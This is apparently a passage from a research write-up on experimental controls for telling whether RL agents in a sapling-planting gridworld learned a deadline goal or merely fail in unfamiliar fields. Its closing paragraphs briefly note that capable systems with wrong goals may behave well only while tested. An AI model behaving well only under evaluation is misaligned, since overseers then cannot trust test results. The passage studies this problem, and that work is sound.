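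To find an agent's stopping point, the tester runs it 100 times and records x_t, the share of runs in which it plants at step t. The stopping point is the step c that best divides this curve into a higher and a lower level:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c \left[\sum_{t \le c}(x_t - \bar{x}_{\text{before}})^2 + \sum_{t > c}(x_t - \bar{x}_{\text{after}})^2\right]$$

The tester does this for each agent separately and reports all 30 stopping points in a group. If half the agents stopped at step 80 and the rest never stopped, the average curve would look like a moderate decline in skill.

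The reward for learning the deadline shrinks relative to the total score as episodes get longer. An agent that never stops planting wastes 10 saplings in the last 20 steps, whatever the limit. It loses a third of the best possible planting score with T = 50, an eighth with T = 100 and about 6% with T = 200. If agents stop at step 30 under the shortest limit but plant to the end under the longest, the weaker incentive to stop may be the reason.

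### Why planting at step 85 proves little

Suppose an agent trained with T = 100 plants a sapling at step 85 that would yield its reward at step 105. If the agent has no clock and no memory, this doesn't show that it values reward at step 105. State aliasing forces it to make the same choice at step 85 as at step 45, and it plants because planting was usually rewarded before training episodes ended. When it planted throughout those episodes, 80% of its saplings yielded their reward, for an average net gain of 1.4 points per sapling planted.

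By the same reasoning, planting throughout earns an average of 0.8 points per sapling with T = 50 and 1.7 with T = 200. An agent that can't tell the time should stop only if most of its saplings fail. With these payoffs, that happens only when the limit is below 30 steps, and then the agent should never plant at all. All the agents without a clock or memory should therefore keep planting past their time limits, and this behavior would not be evidence about the scope of their goals.

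A recurrent agent that counts steps imprecisely might also plant at step 85, even if its goal ends at step 100. Planting a sapling subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and can later add 3, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance of getting the 3 is above one third. If the agent's count is typically off by 10 steps, it does best to keep planting until the count reaches about 85. An agent with an imprecise count should therefore stop slightly after step 80, and the delay should be larger for agents with longer limits if their timing gets less precise over time.

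Agents that bootstrap through the timeout learn to value saplings that give reward after step 100. The tester could train another 30 agents this way as a comparison group with the same skill but no deadline.

Planting at step 85 is informative when the agent has an accurate clock and was trained with the timeout treated as an ending. Such an agent lost a point in training every time it planted at that step. If it still plants that late after long training, it probably hasn't learned the deadline.

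### Crossing the clock with the field

In an ordinary long run, the clock and the field change together, so either could cause a drop in planting. The tester can separate the two by giving an agent a young field with the clock set to a late time, or an old field with the clock set to an early time, and counting the saplings it plants in the next 20 steps.

For agents with T = 100, the early clock starts at step 20 and the late clock at step 80. Both stay within the trained range for all 20 steps, so an unfamiliar clock reading can't cause a drop. The young field has 10 stumps, and the old field has 150, more than any training episode produced. The tester has to build the old field by hand, because an agent that stops planting at step 80 never creates one.

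| Field | Clock | Saplings planted, if the agent has a deadline | Saplings planted, if unfamiliar fields are the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Early | 10 | 10 |
| Young | Late | 2 | 9 |
| Old | Early | 9 | 2 |
| Old | Late | 2 | 2 |

In the deadline column, the late clock nearly stops the planting, and the old field adds only a detour or two. In the other column, the agent ignores the clock and can't cope with the stumps. The last row is the same in both columns, and it is the only late situation an ordinary long run produces, so running the agent longer without separating the clock from the field can't distinguish the two explanations.

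If the rate fell sharply only when both the clock and the field were late, for example from 10 when neither was late to 9 when either one was and 2 when both were, neither a deadline nor a breakdown would be enough by itself to explain the drop. The tester would then have to train the agents on more varied fields and repeat the experiment.

The agent could also use stumps to tell the time. In ordinary training their number rises with time, so an agent might learn to stop planting when it sees 30 or more. It would then stop in the old field whatever its clock showed, and the tester would wrongly blame unfamiliar surroundings. To prevent this, every training episode should begin with a random number of stumps, so that the agent can infer little about the time from them. The agent will then also have seen young fields with late clocks during training.

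The tester should also try starting the clock at step 50, when planting is still worthwhile, and at step 150, beyond the trained range. If the planting rate falls at step 50 too, changing the clock is enough to disrupt the agent's behavior. If the agent plants normally from step 80 to step 100 but stops at a reading of 150, its network probably handles unfamiliar readings badly.

### Agents that keep time in memory

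A recurrent agent without a clock input may count steps in its memory, where the tester can't simply set the time. But if training clears that memory before each episode, an empty memory marks step 0. Training works this way in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which describes the type of agent that Lange and Sprekeler used.

Suppose such an agent has stopped planting by step 90, and the tester clears its memory there. If it stopped because it had counted steps to a deadline, it should start planting again and stop about 80 steps later. If the field caused it to stop, clearing the memory shouldn't make it start again. In the reverse test, the tester copies the memory from step 90 of one run into step 20 of another, where a counting agent should stop planting early.

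Clearing the memory can also disturb the agent by removing everything else it remembered, such as where it had just planted. The agent then finds itself among half-grown saplings with no record of them, which never happens at the start of an episode. The tester can measure this disturbance by clearing the memory at step 20, when planting is worthwhile whether the agent believes it is at step 0 or step 20. Any drop in planting is then a side effect of the clearing. As another check, the tester can swap the memories of two runs at step 50, which changes everything in the memory except the time.

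Some agents can still tell how much time has passed after a memory reset. Deverett and colleagues trained an agent without memory that timed intervals by moving its gaze along a path, and a planting agent might similarly track time by working across the field row by row. The tester should therefore also move the agent to a random place. Pardo and colleagues note that many agents receive a stack of recent observations, and the tester has to replace those too.

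### Other controls

One control is to briefly tune the agent on longer episodes. If an agent that has stopped planting needs 20,000 steps of tuning to plant normally again, and a new agent needs a million, the first agent had kept most of its skill. This control can't replace the crossed test, because a confusing clock reading could give the same result.

Mushroom picking tests whether the skill is intact without any extra training. An agent with a deadline should stop planting at step 80 but keep picking mushrooms until step 100, because they give reward immediately. An agent that can no longer find its way around the field should get worse at both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check by recording how well their agents pursued the easier substitute goal, which they had never used for training. In Keys and Chests, where such a goal is hard to define, they counted the keys an agent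 carried. Those mazes had at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys could still collect keys but was using that ability poorly.

A random agent provides a baseline. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that in Monster Gridworld, the agents trained on 100 and 200 steps still collected shields after the monsters were gone, but at about the rate of a random agent, so they probably ran into those shields by accident. If a random agent plants 4 saplings in 20 steps, an agent that plants 2 and still picks plenty of mushrooms is avoiding planting, while one that plants 4 and finds few mushrooms may just be wandering.

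Another control varies the limit during training, say by drawing T at random between 50 and 200 for each episode. If the clock shows the time left, the agent should stop planting with 20 steps to go, whatever the limit. If the clock shows only the steps so far, the agent can't know when its episode will end. At step t, from step 50 on, the chance that the episode lasts another 20 steps is

$$\frac{180 - t}{200 - t}$$

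Planting has a positive expected reward while this is above one third, so the agent should stop planting at step 170 in every run that gets that far. Both kinds of agent would have encountered long-used fields in training, so if either stops planting, unfamiliar surroundings are a less likely cause.

Finally, the test runs should be long enough to show a behavior's rate rise and fall, as in the peak procedure with rats. Planting starts at a high rate, so only its fall is visible. Mushroom picking should rise when planting stops, and it might fall again after the limit. A peak in picking that moves with T would be strong evidence of learned timing. If picking didn't fall, that would be little evidence against learned timing, because an agent whose goal has ended has no reason to stop picking mushrooms. If planting resumes later in the run, the agent's internal clock may have restarted.

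### What each result would justify

| Result | Supported conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at steps 30, 80 and 180, and plants 10, 2 and 9 in the first three crossed tests | The agent learned a deadline from its time limit | Whether it would apply one in other tasks |
| Plants 10, 9 and 2 in the same tests | Its skill fails in unfamiliar fields | The scope of its goal |
| Has an accurate clock but plants past T − 20 and past T | It does not act on a deadline at T | Whether its horizon rolls or has no end |
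| Has no way to tell time and plants past T | Its skill lasts | The scope of its goal |
| Fades from the first steps under every limit | It makes errors at a steady rate | The scope of its goal |

To investigate the third row, the tester could train new agents on saplings with many different payback times, each shown on a label, and see which saplings they refuse. An agent with a rolling horizon of 50 steps should plant a sapling that pays after 40 steps and refuse one that pays after 60. An agent whose goal has no end but whose discount is 0.99 should refuse saplings that pay after more than about 109 steps, because 3 points that far away are worth less than 1 point now. Refusals that start near 109 steps would therefore not be evidence of a rolling horizon.

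### Can behavior distinguish a goal from a habit?

An agent might follow the rule "plant until the clock shows 80" without having a goal that ends at step 100. During training, the rule and the goal lead to the same behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue more generally, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that no one can measure objectively whether a system is directed toward a goal. One difficulty is that any goal has more detailed versions that are hard to tell apart from it. Their example is winning a tennis match and winning it in less than n minutes. Scoring points by step 100 is likewise a more detailed version of scoring points at any time.

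They also argue that behavior can't reveal a goal when nothing the agent does affects whether the goal is achieved. In a maze with no cheese, you can't tell a mouse that wanders at random from one that is doing its best to find cheese. An agent past its deadline is in much the same position, so the planting test concentrates on the steps before T.

Looking inside the network may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. The networks were simple and the program was given only raw weights, so the result doesn't rule out finding a clock in an agent's activity, as Deverett and colleagues did.

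The narrow rule about step 80 is easy to test. The tester trains agents on saplings with labelled payback times of 10 and 40 steps, then offers one labelled 25. An agent that has only learned a stopping step for each familiar label has no rule for the new one. An agent that takes into account whether the payment will arrive by step 100 should stop at step 75. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a similar argument from animal psychology by Heyes and Dickinson, who held that only strict laboratory conditions can show whether an animal acts on intentions, and that seeing it approach food isn't enough.

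A more elaborate habit, such as a rule that interpolates between familiar payback times, could still pass this test, and no finite set of tests excludes every such rule. But a rule that stops at the right step for every limit, payback time and field makes the same predictions in those situations as a goal with a deadline, and the purpose of the test is to predict the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al.) likewise counts a goal as consistent with an agent's behavior if the behavior can be seen as performing the task well, without requiring an internal representation of the goal or a desire to reach it.

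Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They recommend simulations that show how behavior changes as constraints vary, and the crossed test is a small example. Its result is evidence of how the agent acts in the situations tested, and weaker evidence for situations less like them.

More capable systems raise a problem that better controls can't solve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals may behave well because good behavior is useful to it, so success in tests becomes weaker evidence of what it is pursuing. Carlsmith describes the same difficulty with models that understand their training, since what matters most is how they behave when they are no longer being tested. He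 therefore suggests studying the parts of the problem separately. A planting agent suits this approach because it has no reason to hide its deadline from a tester.
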